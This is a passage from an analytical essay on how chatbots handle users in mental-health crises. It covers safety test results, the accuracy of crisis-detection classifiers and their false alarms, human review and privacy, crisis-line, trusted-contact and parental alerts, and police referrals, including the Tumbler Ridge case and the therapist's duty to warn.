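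A small company that builds a companion or a game character on one of these models starts with the less protected version. Unless the company adds its own safeguards, a child who confides in that character may get answers that the model's own app would have blocked. Tests through a developer interface can therefore make a consumer app look more dangerous than it is, or occasionally safer.

Refusing more often is not always safer. When the researchers wrote that they were having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Grok answered directly every time through the developer interface but never in its app. Useful advice would have counted as a direct answer, so the app never gave the kind of reply a person in crisis needs, even if some of its deflections pointed to a crisis line.

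### Newer versions

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) compared two small OpenAI models released about a year apart and three models from other companies. The researchers took 2,046 user messages from public mental health datasets, collected three replies to each from every model, and used a language model to score the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). The older OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, averaged 4.55, and the newer gpt-5-nano averaged 4.94. The older model often answered suicidal messages with a stock apology for being unable to provide the help the user needed. The newer one more often gave concrete resources and simple ways to calm down.

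The share of replies that were harmful ranged from 0.26% for gpt-5-nano to 2.79% for xAI's grok-4-fast. These rates are low partly because about 60% of the messages showed no crisis. Among messages about self-harm, 17.5% of grok-4-fast's replies were harmful, whereas gpt-5-nano's rate did not exceed 1.2% in any category. Every model performed poorly when a user asked for dangerous information without explaining why.

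A new version of a chatbot can improve on one measure and get worse on another. Nepal and colleagues tested two consecutive versions of five chatbots, and in every pair the newer version stopped recommending outside help after fewer refusals from the user. For the two OpenAI pairs, the number of refusals fell by about half. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teenage mode. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but some other protections failed and some got worse. In SAFE-Teen, without the special instructions, Gemini 4 Argon failed 52.6% of the criteria on acute harm, about the same as the older Gemini 3.6 Flash at 51.8%. A good result for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, and each release needs its own test.

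### Why the differences matter

With the same six characters, the worst product in the Singapore test drew about twelve times as many red flags as the best. In SAFE-Teen, a few lines of instructions prevented more than two-fifths of the failures. As with delusional spirals, this variation counts against the claim that unsupervised use is intrinsically unsafe, because much of the danger in these tests depends on decisions that companies could change. Liao and colleagues call the harm from companion apps "structural", but they are describing the behavior of particular products, which companies can redesign.

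But no product passed everything. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best results in Singapore and still received at least one red flag in 46.7% of conversations. All 18 models in SAFE-Teen failed some criteria even with the special instructions. An operator that relies on the model alone will let some dangerous replies through, which is a strong reason to add safeguards such as detectors that run outside the model. Those safeguards also need to trigger an effective response. In one Singapore conversation, Character.AI's content filter interrupted only at turn 18, long after the user had disclosed a plan, and the same harmful conversation resumed one turn later.

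The tests don't show that these remaining failures can never be eliminated. They cover products on sale in 2025 and 2026, and some of the failures may come from the scoring, since the clinicians in SAFE-Teen often disagreed about the same reply. None of these researchers tested a nurse, a crisis counsellor or a friend on the same scenarios, so nobody knows how a competent human would score. The results fit "unsafe by default" better than "intrinsically unsafe", because products differ enormously and users can't tell by looking which are safe.

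### From simulated users to real people

Simulated users may not behave like real ones. Nepal and colleagues' user refused help in the same words in every conversation, while a real person might explain, hesitate or relent. The clinicians who checked SAFE-Teen's simulated teenager found it very or mostly realistic, but no teenagers checked it. The researchers also deliberately chose difficult scenarios, so a failure rate of 24.9% does not mean that a quarter of teenagers' real conversations with chatbots go wrong.

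The conversations are also short. Twenty exchanges may take half an hour, whereas real users may return to a chatbot for months, and safeguards can weaken over a long history. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) extends the method to 60 sessions per simulated user, with a crisis after the thirtieth. This tests whether a chatbot brings up an earlier crisis at the right moment, though models still play both sides of the conversation.

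Model raters are good enough to detect large differences between products but unreliable for small ones. In SAFE-Teen, the rater matched the majority of clinicians 91% of the time, but mostly on whether a criterion applied. Both scored the quality of a reply in only 58 cases, and their agreement on those was moderate. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues' rater came within one point of a human expert's score 84% of the time, compared with 95% between two experts. That rater, gpt-4o-mini, was also one of the models under test, so it scored its own replies.

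The largest gap in this evidence is that the tests used simulated people, so their scores measure how closely a reply follows good practice but not whether it helps or harms anyone. Following good practice may not improve outcomes. Nepal and colleagues note that only a minority of people who see a crisis line's number while searching online about suicide call it. Nobody has tested whether a suicidal person who has refused that number once is more likely to call it after the tenth reminder or to close the app.

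## Monitoring conversations for signs of danger

A supervisor's first job is to notice when something is wrong. Monitoring gives this job to software, and people usually check some of what it finds. If software can do this well, it becomes much harder to defend the sixth premise of the argument against unsupervised chatbots, which is that no feasible safeguard can do the supervisor's work.

### From message to reviewer

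About 250 million people a week use ChatGPT by voice, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). If monitoring software converts speech to text before checking for danger, it loses the sobs, slurred words and long silences that a person on the telephone would notice.

Next, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) scores the message on how likely it is to signal danger. The operator sets a threshold, and any score above it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more people in danger but produces more false alarms. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes shown content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had scored its severity too low. The company was adjusting its thresholds in response.

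The first classifier has to use little enough computing power to run on every message, so some systems add a slower check. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) describe one such system, built by the company Sword Health, where most of them work. A small classifier processes each new message together with the earlier ones. It passes suspicious cases to a reasoning model, which filters out figures of speech and accounts of past events. If the second model confirms the danger, the software instructs the chatbot how to reply, based on clinical guidelines.

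The chatbot itself needs no retraining. In simulated conversations that psychologists rated, the estimated chance of a proper response to danger rose from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat and from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model.

Operators can also switch a conversation to another model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that conversations with signs of acute distress would go to a slower reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had picked. A month later, an OpenAI guide (2025) described this routing as in use, but the company had decided to send many of these conversations to the faster GPT-5 Instant so that help would come sooner.

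Finally, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a small team of trained people who review possible self-harm cases, ideally within an hour, before ChatGPT alerts someone the user has chosen. Flagging a message helps only if someone acts on it. The Raines allege that OpenAI's system flagged Adam's messages but did not intervene, according to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*.

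### One message or the whole conversation

Scoring each message separately is fast and requires no record of earlier messages. But whether a message is alarming can depend on its context. A question about finding a new home for a dog may be a warning sign if the user wrote an hour earlier that nobody would miss them, but not if they are simply moving abroad.

Areias and colleagues measured their monitor's sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches) and specificity (the share of harmless cases it does not flag). On individual messages, sensitivity was 57% and specificity was 96%. When they instead checked whether it had raised an alarm anywhere in the conversation, sensitivity rose to 92% and specificity fell to 85%.

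Much of the difference in sensitivity comes from timing. The monitor first raised the alarm at the same message as the psychologists in 55% of the dangerous conversations, and two or more messages later in 21%. The psychologists often disagreed about when the danger began, so a short delay isn't necessarily a mistake, but the chatbot might give a harmful reply before the alarm.

Specificity fell because every message is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and a user sends 100 messages a week. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm that week is:

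1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

A specificity of 99.9% per message is therefore only about 90.5% per user per week. In practice the errors would cluster, since a nurse or a crime novelist might trigger the classifier every week while most people never did. But it still matters whether a published figure refers to messages, conversations or people.

Some warning signs are spread across several conversations. In OpenAI's tests, the notes that ChatGPT carries forward to detect them averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes. A mistaken note could make a later, innocent question look dangerous. Following someone over time also requires the operator to keep more of what they have written, so better detection can mean less privacy.

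These notes, like Areias and colleagues' monitor, cover only self-harm and harm to others. Neither was designed to detect a delusional spiral in which the user threatens nobody, although the course of the conversation matters most for that kind of harm.

### How accurate monitors are

There is no reliable average for the accuracy of crisis detectors in mental health chatbots. Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 systems and found that most developers had not reported detection accuracy. One chatbot, HopeBot, which relied on written instructions to the model, failed to recognise simulated suicidal messages.

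The best evidence comes from tests of individual monitors. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a filter made by the health technology company Verily on 1,800 invented messages, half of them depicting crises, and then on 794 messages from a dataset compiled by NVIDIA.

In *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026) validated ASTRA, a monitor that assesses whole conversations. It instructs GPT-5-chat to look for eight kinds of risk, including bad replies from the chatbot. Clinicians wrote 100 conversations for the test, some with subtle signs of danger and some with obvious ones.

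Evidence from real users is rarer. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot whose maker employs most of the researchers. Ash has its own two-stage classifier. For the audit, the team ran a separate language model over every conversation four times, and clinicians checked cases that this model had flagged but Ash's classifier had not.

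| Monitor | What it assessed | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter (Nelson and colleagues) | Single messages, Verily's own set | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| Verily's filter (Nelson and colleagues) | Single messages, NVIDIA's set | 98.2% | 85.9% |
| OpenAI's general moderation model (Nelson and colleagues) | Single messages, Verily's own set | 41.9% | 99.9% |
| Areias and colleagues' monitor | Whole simulated conversations | 92% | 85% |
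| ASTRA (Szoke and colleagues) | User's thoughts of self-harm, whole conversations | 100% | 100% |
| ASTRA (Szoke and colleagues) | Chatbot's bad replies to those thoughts | 74% | 100% |
| Audit model for Ash (Stamatis and colleagues) | Random sample of 600 real conversations | Too few cases | 99.2% |

Verily's own messages were fairly easy to classify. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright, and the harmless ones were about topics such as appointments and insurance bills. On NVIDIA's messages, the filter wrongly flagged about one harmless message in seven.

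ASTRA's perfect score is encouraging because the test included subtle cases. But with only 100 conversations, ASTRA's true specificity for self-harm could be as low as 95%, and Szoke and colleagues warn that the results don't show it is ready for real use. It was also much better at detecting a distressed user than at detecting a chatbot that was making things worse, so it could miss the failures that worry critics most.

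The Ash sample contained too few dangerous conversations to measure the audit model's sensitivity. The model flagged 11 of the 600 conversations. Clinicians confirmed six of these and found no cases among the rest, but a model that caught only 61% of cases would still catch all six about one time in 20. In the wider audit, clinicians found three mentions of self-injury that had received no crisis resources, and no such failures involving suicide. However, they had mostly reviewed conversations the audit model had flagged, so they could have missed cases that both systems overlooked.

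A human supervisor would make mistakes too. Nelson and colleagues cite research in which clinicians were only slightly better than chance at detecting psychiatric crises. That doesn't show that software is better, because real patients are much harder to assess than invented messages that say everything outright. Morrin and colleagues point out that some of the patients at highest risk say the least, and that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind.

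### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. The 0.15% estimate for signs of suicidal planning, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), means 1,500 people among 1,000,000 weekly users. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity per user would produce:

- 1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350 true alarms, and 150 misses
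- 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985 false alarms

About 12% of alarms are real, or 1,350/(1,350 + 9,985). For every person it flags who is in danger, the monitor flags more than seven who are not. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very good test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Raising sensitivity to 99% would barely help, because only about 13% of alarms would then be real. Specificity matters much more because it applies to the 998,500 people who are not in danger. The next table keeps sensitivity at 90% and scales the result to ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

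| Specificity | False alarms per million users | Share of alarms that are real | All alarms per week at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49,925 | 3% | 61.5 million |
| 99% | 9,985 | 12% | 13.6 million |
| 99.9% | About 1,000 | 57% | 2.8 million |

ASTRA's results are compatible with every row of this table, so a perfect score on 100 conversations is weak evidence about large-scale use. If Verily's filter performed as it did on NVIDIA's messages, only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

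A second check can remove many false alarms while keeping most of the true ones. Suppose it keeps 95% of the true alarms from the 99% row and rejects 90% of the false ones. About 1,280 true alarms and 1,000 false ones remain, so 56% are real, and the two checks together still catch about 85% of cases. These rates are invented, and two similar models may make the same mistakes, but the calculation shows why developers use more than one stage.

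Even when an alarm is correct, the person is unlikely to die by suicide that week. At the world's average suicide rate, fewer than two in a million people would die by suicide in a given week, compared with 1,350 true alarms. A reviewer cannot know which of those 1,350 people would die without help, so treating every alarm as an emergency would subject many people to drastic measures they don't need.

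### Human review at a company's full scale

A reviewer who spent five minutes on each alarm, which is quick for a long and painful conversation, could review 480 in a 40-hour week. At 99% specificity, the company would need more than 28,000 full-time reviewers to handle 13.6 million alarms. At 99.9%, it would still need almost 5,900.

A team of 100 could review 48,000 alarms a week. Even if the monitor made no mistakes, those alarms would cover less than 3% of the 1.8 million users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's "small team" can therefore see only a small part of the distress on ChatGPT, unless the company's estimate of that distress is far too high.

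Stamatis and colleagues ran into this problem with just 10,000 conversations. In their first batch, clinicians reviewed every conversation that the live classifier missed and the audit model flagged in at least one of four runs. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so for the second batch the team required three flags out of four. They raised the threshold because staff time was short, not because of how dangerous the conversations were.

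Nelson and colleagues conclude that human oversight is essential because false alarms would otherwise burden users who are not in crisis. That is sensible in a clinic. In the trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot, clinicians supervised every reply and had to correct it 13 times, but Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that anyone could supervise a chatbot this closely on a large scale. For a product with a billion users, requiring a person to check every alarm would mean setting the alarm threshold so high that most people in danger would not trigger it.

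Setting different thresholds for different responses would work better. If the software wrongly makes a reply more cautious or shows a crisis line, the harm is usually small, so it can do this even when only 12% of alarms are real. Alerting a relative or the police is much more serious and should require stronger evidence and a human decision. The milder responses also have a drawback, since Morrin and colleagues warn that frequent interruptions may drive users away.

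With such an arrangement, software can do a useful part of the supervisor's work, especially when users state the danger plainly. That weakens the sixth premise but doesn't refute it, because a monitor with 90% sensitivity would still miss 150 people in every million, and nobody would check on most of those it caught.

### Who reads the conversations, and for how long

Many people confide in a chatbot because no person is listening. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest that users may disclose suicidal thoughts more freely to a chatbot than to a human. Monitoring with human review reduces that privacy.

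OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained staff assess flagged activity, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. The company limits their access and binds them to confidentiality. These measures reduce the risk of leaks and idle curiosity, but a stranger may still read about someone's marriage or illness. If 12% of alarms are real, almost nine in ten of the people whose conversations are reviewed are not in the danger that was flagged.

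Keeping the records creates a separate risk that a hacker, a court or a future owner of the company will gain access to them. OpenAI keeps its safety notes "only for a limited time" but does not specify how long. A fixed period would be better. It would have to be long enough to connect warning signs several weeks apart, but every extra week would prolong the exposure of users who were never in danger.

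People may stop confiding in a chatbot if they know that someone may read their conversations. Weizenbaum's users objected when he proposed to look through their exchanges with ELIZA, but none of the accuracy studies measured whether monitoring changes what people disclose. The effect could be large enough to cancel out an improvement in the software. If a fifth of the 1,500 people in danger kept quiet, a monitor with 90% sensitivity would detect 1,080 of them instead of 1,350, the same number as if its sensitivity had dropped to 72%. The 300 who kept quiet would also lose whatever help the chatbot might have given them. Others might learn which words trigger an alarm and use euphemisms.

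The audit of Ash avoided part of this problem by using de-identified conversations from people who had agreed to share them for research. This is a good way to test a monitor, although people who agree to share may differ from those who refuse. It can't protect a particular user, because nobody can contact a person whose identity has been removed.

### Monitoring on the user's own device

A classifier could run on the user's phone or laptop instead of the operator's servers. When it detected danger, it could display a crisis line or suggest calling a friend, without alerting anyone else. With the user's permission, it could also send a relative a short alert that contained none of the conversation. The warning notes could stay on the device too. The developers of Wellness Buddy, a chatbot in Olisaeloka and colleagues' review, similarly proposed storing users' data where only the user could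 access it.

On-device monitoring would keep the alarm private, but most chatbots' language models run on the operator's servers, which already receive the conversation. The conversation would be fully private only if the chatbot also ran on the device.

Running the classifier on the user's phone would also make mistakes harder to find and correct. No reviewer could dismiss a false alarm before the user saw it, and the operator could not easily count the cases the classifier missed. A phone has less computing power than a data centre, so it may have to run a less accurate model. A user could also switch the monitor off.

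As a compromise, the operator could scan conversations automatically but let a person open one only after a second check, or when the user asks for help. Nobody would then read most users' conversations. The alert can also be brief. OpenAI's Trusted Contact notification gives only the general reason for concern, although the company's reviewers see more than the contact does.

### Whether therapists' exceptions justify monitoring

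Supporters of monitoring can reply that conversations with clinicians aren't completely private either. Nelson and colleagues point out that clinicians must often report the kinds of danger their filter screens for, such as abuse or threats of violence. Patients still confide in therapists, so some limit on privacy is compatible with trust.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an operator should never act on what a user writes, but it is weaker as a defence of routine human review. A therapist breaks confidentiality after hearing something alarming from a patient who chose to talk to them, whereas a reviewer opens a stranger's conversation to check for anything alarming, and usually finds nothing. Unlike the reviewer, who has only the transcript, the therapist can also ask the patient what they meant before telling anyone else.

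Therapists normally explain the exceptions to confidentiality at the start of treatment, so patients can decide what to say. Operators could do the same before a user's first personal conversation by explaining in a few plain sentences what the software looks for, who may read a flagged conversation and when the company deletes the record. Some people would probably say less as a result, but they would know who might read what they write.

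## Getting a person in crisis to human help

When monitoring software raises an alarm, the operator must decide how to respond. The options range from showing the user a telephone number to calling the police. The table lists them in order of intrusiveness, using ChatGPT as the example where OpenAI describes such a feature.

| Response | What triggers it | Who decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
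| Showing a crisis line | Talk of suicide or self-harm | Software, then the user, who may or may not call | Seconds |
| Connecting the user directly | The user accepts an offer | The user | As soon as a counsellor is free |
| Alerting a chosen contact | A serious concern about suicide | OpenAI's reviewers | Within about an hour, if OpenAI meets its aim |
| Alerting a parent | Possible acute distress on a linked teenage account | Software and OpenAI's reviewers | No stated target |
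| Calling the police | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | OpenAI's investigators and lawyers | Days, in one known case |

### Crisis lines

ChatGPT can display a panel headed "Help is available" with a local crisis line, such as 988 in the United States. Nobody else learns about the exchange, and a user who was never in danger can close the panel and continue the conversation.

Showing a crisis line number still leaves the person in crisis to make the call, and most people who see one in online searches don't. Even if every caller benefited, that wouldn't show that displaying the number helps, because people willing to call may differ from those who aren't. If OpenAI is right that ChatGPT repeatedly directed Adam Raine to seek help, those repeated referrals were not enough to prevent his death.

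The wording can also put people off. For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (2026), Cha, Shukla and colleagues interviewed 19 social workers, therapists, psychologists and others who work with vulnerable young people. The researchers wrote 12 messages from imaginary children in trouble, based on documented cases of harm, and collected real chatbots' replies. Each practitioner judged the replies to two or three of the messages.

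In one message, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a partner aged 33. A practitioner pointed out that a child who doesn't see such a relationship as abuse would not call a number labelled "national sexual assault". The practitioner also thought that telling children that school staff are mandatory reporters, though true, would probably scare most of them out of asking for help. Others wanted the list to start with the most useful person, such as a school counsellor, and to include local services instead of generic ones. But a chatbot can recommend a nearby clinic only if it knows where the child lives, and some practitioners did not want it to ask.

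The practitioners also criticized refusals, which many safety tests count as a pass. One worried that a child who has always felt alone, and then finally asks for support and gets none, will conclude that there is no point in asking anyone. The practitioners judged single replies that the researchers had chosen for their variety, and no young people took part. The study therefore shows how a reply could deter a child, but not how often this happens.

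### Connecting the user directly

A chatbot could instead offer to open a call or text chat with a counsellor. If the user agreed, the software could pass on a short summary so that they didn't have to explain everything again. Moore and colleagues suggested a version in which the crisis responder joins the existing conversation.

Giving people in crisis a button that connects them to a counsellor, instead of a number to contact, could get more of them to human help, since every extra step plausibly loses people. An operator could test this by randomly assigning users to see either the button or the usual number, then counting how many in each group talk to a counsellor for more than a minute or two. The test would show whether the button got more people to a counsellor, but not whether the conversation helped them.

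The main risk is that nobody answers. Suppose 5% (an invented share) of the 1.8 million weekly ChatGPT users who may show signs of suicidal planning accepted the offer, which would mean 90,000 conversations a week. If each conversation took half an hour and each counsellor could manage 25 hours of them a week, the service would need 1,800 counsellors. A large AI company could pay for them, but if it sent the calls to existing crisis lines instead, the queues would grow for everyone. A long wait could be especially harmful to someone who has just been persuaded to talk.

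### A contact the user chose

In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature for adults that works as follows:

1. The user names one other adult, who must accept the invitation within a week.
2. If software detects talk of suicide that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with them first and suggests how to begin.
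3. Trained reviewers read the conversation.
4. If they share the concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the app.

OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* includes a sample message to a trusted contact. The message names the user, says that the user discussed suicide in a worrying way, and asks the contact to reach out. It adds that the contact is not responsible for keeping the user safe. The trusted contacts feature covers only personal accounts, and OpenAI warns that it is not an emergency service.

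Trusted Contact respects the user's wishes much more than a secret alert would, because the user chooses the contact in advance and gets a warning before anyone reads the conversation. But the warning also gives the user time to take back what they wrote. Users can remove their contact at any time, and someone determined to be left alone may do so before the review ends.

OpenAI justifies the feature by saying that social connection is one of the most important protections against suicide. But a message from a company may not produce connection. The contact may be asleep, may panic, or may be a controlling partner who insisted on being chosen. OpenAI's announcement gives no results, which is understandable for a launch, but the company could now compare outcomes for users who were offered the feature early with outcomes for those offered it later.

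The feature also can't help people who have no one to name, such as the 17% in the Verasight survey who would have nobody else to talk to. These people may need an alert more than most.

### Alerting a parent

For teenagers, the contact is instead a parent who links their account to the child's through ChatGPT's parental controls. OpenAI says parents cannot read the conversations, but may get an email, text or push notification if software and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, with only the information needed to keep the child safe.

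For most teenagers, a parent is probably the right person to tell. A parent can check on them, stay up with them all night and ring a doctor in the morning. However, OpenAI's policy includes no figures on how many alerts the company sends or how families react, so the benefit of alerting parents is still an assumption.

Practitioners in Cha and colleagues' study raised concerns about chatbot replies that told children to talk to a parent, because for some children the parent is the danger. One imaginary child did not have enough to eat. A practitioner objected that if a parent's addiction was the cause, the advice would send the child to accuse someone "in the throes of an addiction" of failing as a parent. Another thought that a child whose mother might be abusing drugs could be in more danger after talking to her about it.

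That criticism was about advice, which a child can ignore. An alert to a parent is riskier because the child may have no way to stop it. A teenager who is suicidal because their father beats them could trigger an alert to him. Leaving out the transcript helps, but a furious parent can still demand to know what the child wrote.

Chatbot companies could let every teenager name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, to receive the alert instead. This would be a better safeguard than having reviewers look for signs of abuse before they send anything, because it wouldn't depend on anyone detecting abuse that the child may never have mentioned. A law that imposes a duty to escalate, as California's Adam's Law does, should allow this choice.

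### When a company calls the police

OpenAI treats danger to the user differently from danger to others. In 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. The Chinese technology outlet APPSO still described the same distinction in August 2026, in *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人*.

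This means that if an adult is about to attempt suicide, ignores the crisis line and has no trusted contact, OpenAI has no further step to take. Not calling the police is defensible, since armed officers can make a suicidal crisis worse and fear of them may keep other users from speaking openly. But it leaves a serious gap. Where ambulance services or mobile mental health teams take such calls, a company could contact them instead when death seems imminent and it knows where the user is.

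OpenAI does go to the police when the danger is to someone else. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, though the company did not break the figure down.

APPSO recounts the case of a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida who was arrested after telling ChatGPT in detail how he would kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's software flagged the messages, reviewers read them, and the company told the FBI, which passed the records to the local sheriff's office about six days before the arrest. The woman had tried to block the man, but he kept contacting her from temporary numbers. Detectives compared his texts with the chats. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation.

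Nobody can know whether he would have carried out the threat, but the report probably protected her. It was fairly easy to act on because he had named a victim whom police could find and who had evidence of her own. Six days would have been too slow if he had meant to act that night.

Anthropic has also reported a user to the police. Constantin (2026), in *'You are never truly anonymous'*, writes that deputies arrested a Florida woman at home after she allegedly told Claude she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office. She faces a second-degree felony charge, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*.

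### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and younger half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026)

OpenAI's software had detected her account eight months earlier, in June 2025, according to a letter to Canada's AI minister from the company's vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026). Human reviewers considered whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not report it because, in O'Leary's words, they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

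OpenAI has acknowledged all this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. The Logic, a Canadian news site, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI employees discussed whether to contact Canadian police about the messages, which included references to gun violence.

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April 2026, and 30 other people who had been at the school sued in early September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI's investigators had found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The September complaints allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy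 officer, calls it "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved in the decision, and denies that public relations played any part. In the remarks Bond quotes, he does not say whether the investigators recommended telling the RCMP.

British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September, after its premier accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province argues in its complaint that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). No court has tested the allegations.

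Plaintiffs also blame the chatbot's replies. Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* covers one such allegation. OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote selectively. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests over 1,800 times and urged her to get professional help more than 500 times. These totals don't show what the other replies contained. On 3 December a federal judge ordered the release of the chat logs, with narrow redactions for material such as advice about weapons, so outsiders will be able to check more of both accounts.

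The province can fairly say "could", but nothing stronger. After a call, the police would have had to find her, judge the threat serious and have legal grounds to act, and any action they took would have had to stay effective for eight months.

### The threshold then and now

When OpenAI banned the account, its policy was to report users only if there was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (quoted in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, by the Canadian law professor Geist, 2026). The harm had to be imminent, and the attack was still eight months away in June 2025, so the reviewers may have applied the rule correctly. A rule like this suits a man who is about to drive to his former girlfriend's gym, but it works badly for a teenager whose interest in violence grows over most of a year.

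O'Leary's letter describes a looser rule. Users no longer have to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI can report them, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under these criteria. The April 2026 policy still requires an imminent and credible risk, so the decision to report depends heavily on how reviewers interpret "imminent".

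It is also unclear when the rule changed, and OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked for the date. O'Leary wrote on 26 February that the company had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", which suggests that at least some of the change came before the shooting. If so, OpenAI may already have had a rule that would have covered the account but not applied it to people it had banned earlier. Whenever a company loosens its criteria, it should review the accounts it has already banned for violence, which would take much less work than scanning every new conversation.

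The ban did little good. It ended OpenAI's view of the first account without getting her help, and she opened another. In October 2026 OpenAI announced plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone fixates on violence. That may stop a harmful exchange, but it has the same drawback as the ban unless the chatbot also connects the user with someone. A middle option is missing, such as a referral to a local team of clinicians and police who specialise in assessing threats and can visit without making an arrest.

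### Whether a therapist's duty to warn applies

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits, arguing that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn. It has also denied a duty to warn in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

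The therapist's duty comes from a California case. A student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her in 1969. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that when a therapist knows, or by the standards of the profession should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person, which might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. Other states' rules vary, and California later narrowed its own to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

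Part of this reasoning applies to an AI company. Once reviewers have read a serious threat, they know something the victim does not and can pass it on with little effort. The Florida analyst told ChatGPT that his former girlfriend was unaware of his threats. It is hard to see why her right to a warning should depend on whether he had confided in a psychologist or a chatbot.

But the law does not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist has examined the patient, and a court can judge the therapist's mistakes against the standards of the profession, but neither is true of a chat reviewer.

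The "should have known" part of the rule would be particularly troublesome. If OpenAI were liable for every threat it ought to have noticed among more than a billion users, its safest course would be to report almost anything violent. A duty limited to threats that a reviewer has read and judged serious would be easier to defend. But the law would also have to require companies to look for threats, or they could avoid the duty by employing no reviewers.

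Even a therapist might not have had a duty to warn in the Tumbler Ridge case. Under California's narrower rule, the duty would apply only if Van Rootselaar had made a serious threat against people the therapist could reasonably identify. The original Tarasoff case also shows the limits of relying on the police, who knew about the danger to Tarasoff but released the man who later killed her. OpenAI's policy mentions notifying law enforcement but not warning the person under threat.

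CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, compares AI companies to banks instead. Banks must by law report transactions linked to money laundering, and do not set their own reporting threshold. This comparison does not depend on a clinical relationship. However, banks generally report to a specialised agency that analyses what they send, whereas police may go straight to someone's home after a report about a chat. A similar agency for threats, with clinicians on staff, would make mandatory reporting safer.

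### The cost of reporting too much

After a massacre, all the pressure on companies is to report more users to the police, because a company that fails to report a killer faces dozens of lawsuits, while pointless police visits rarely make the news.

Suppose that 120 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users were planning a killing in a given year, and that OpenAI, after every check, wrongly reported one user in 100,000. Even if it caught all 120, it would also send police to 12,000 people who were planning nothing, so 99% of the visits would be mistakes. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's current threshold is evidently much stricter, since it makes only 200 referrals a quarter, or about 800 a year. But if the company lowered its threshold carelessly, mistaken reports would quickly outnumber correct ones.

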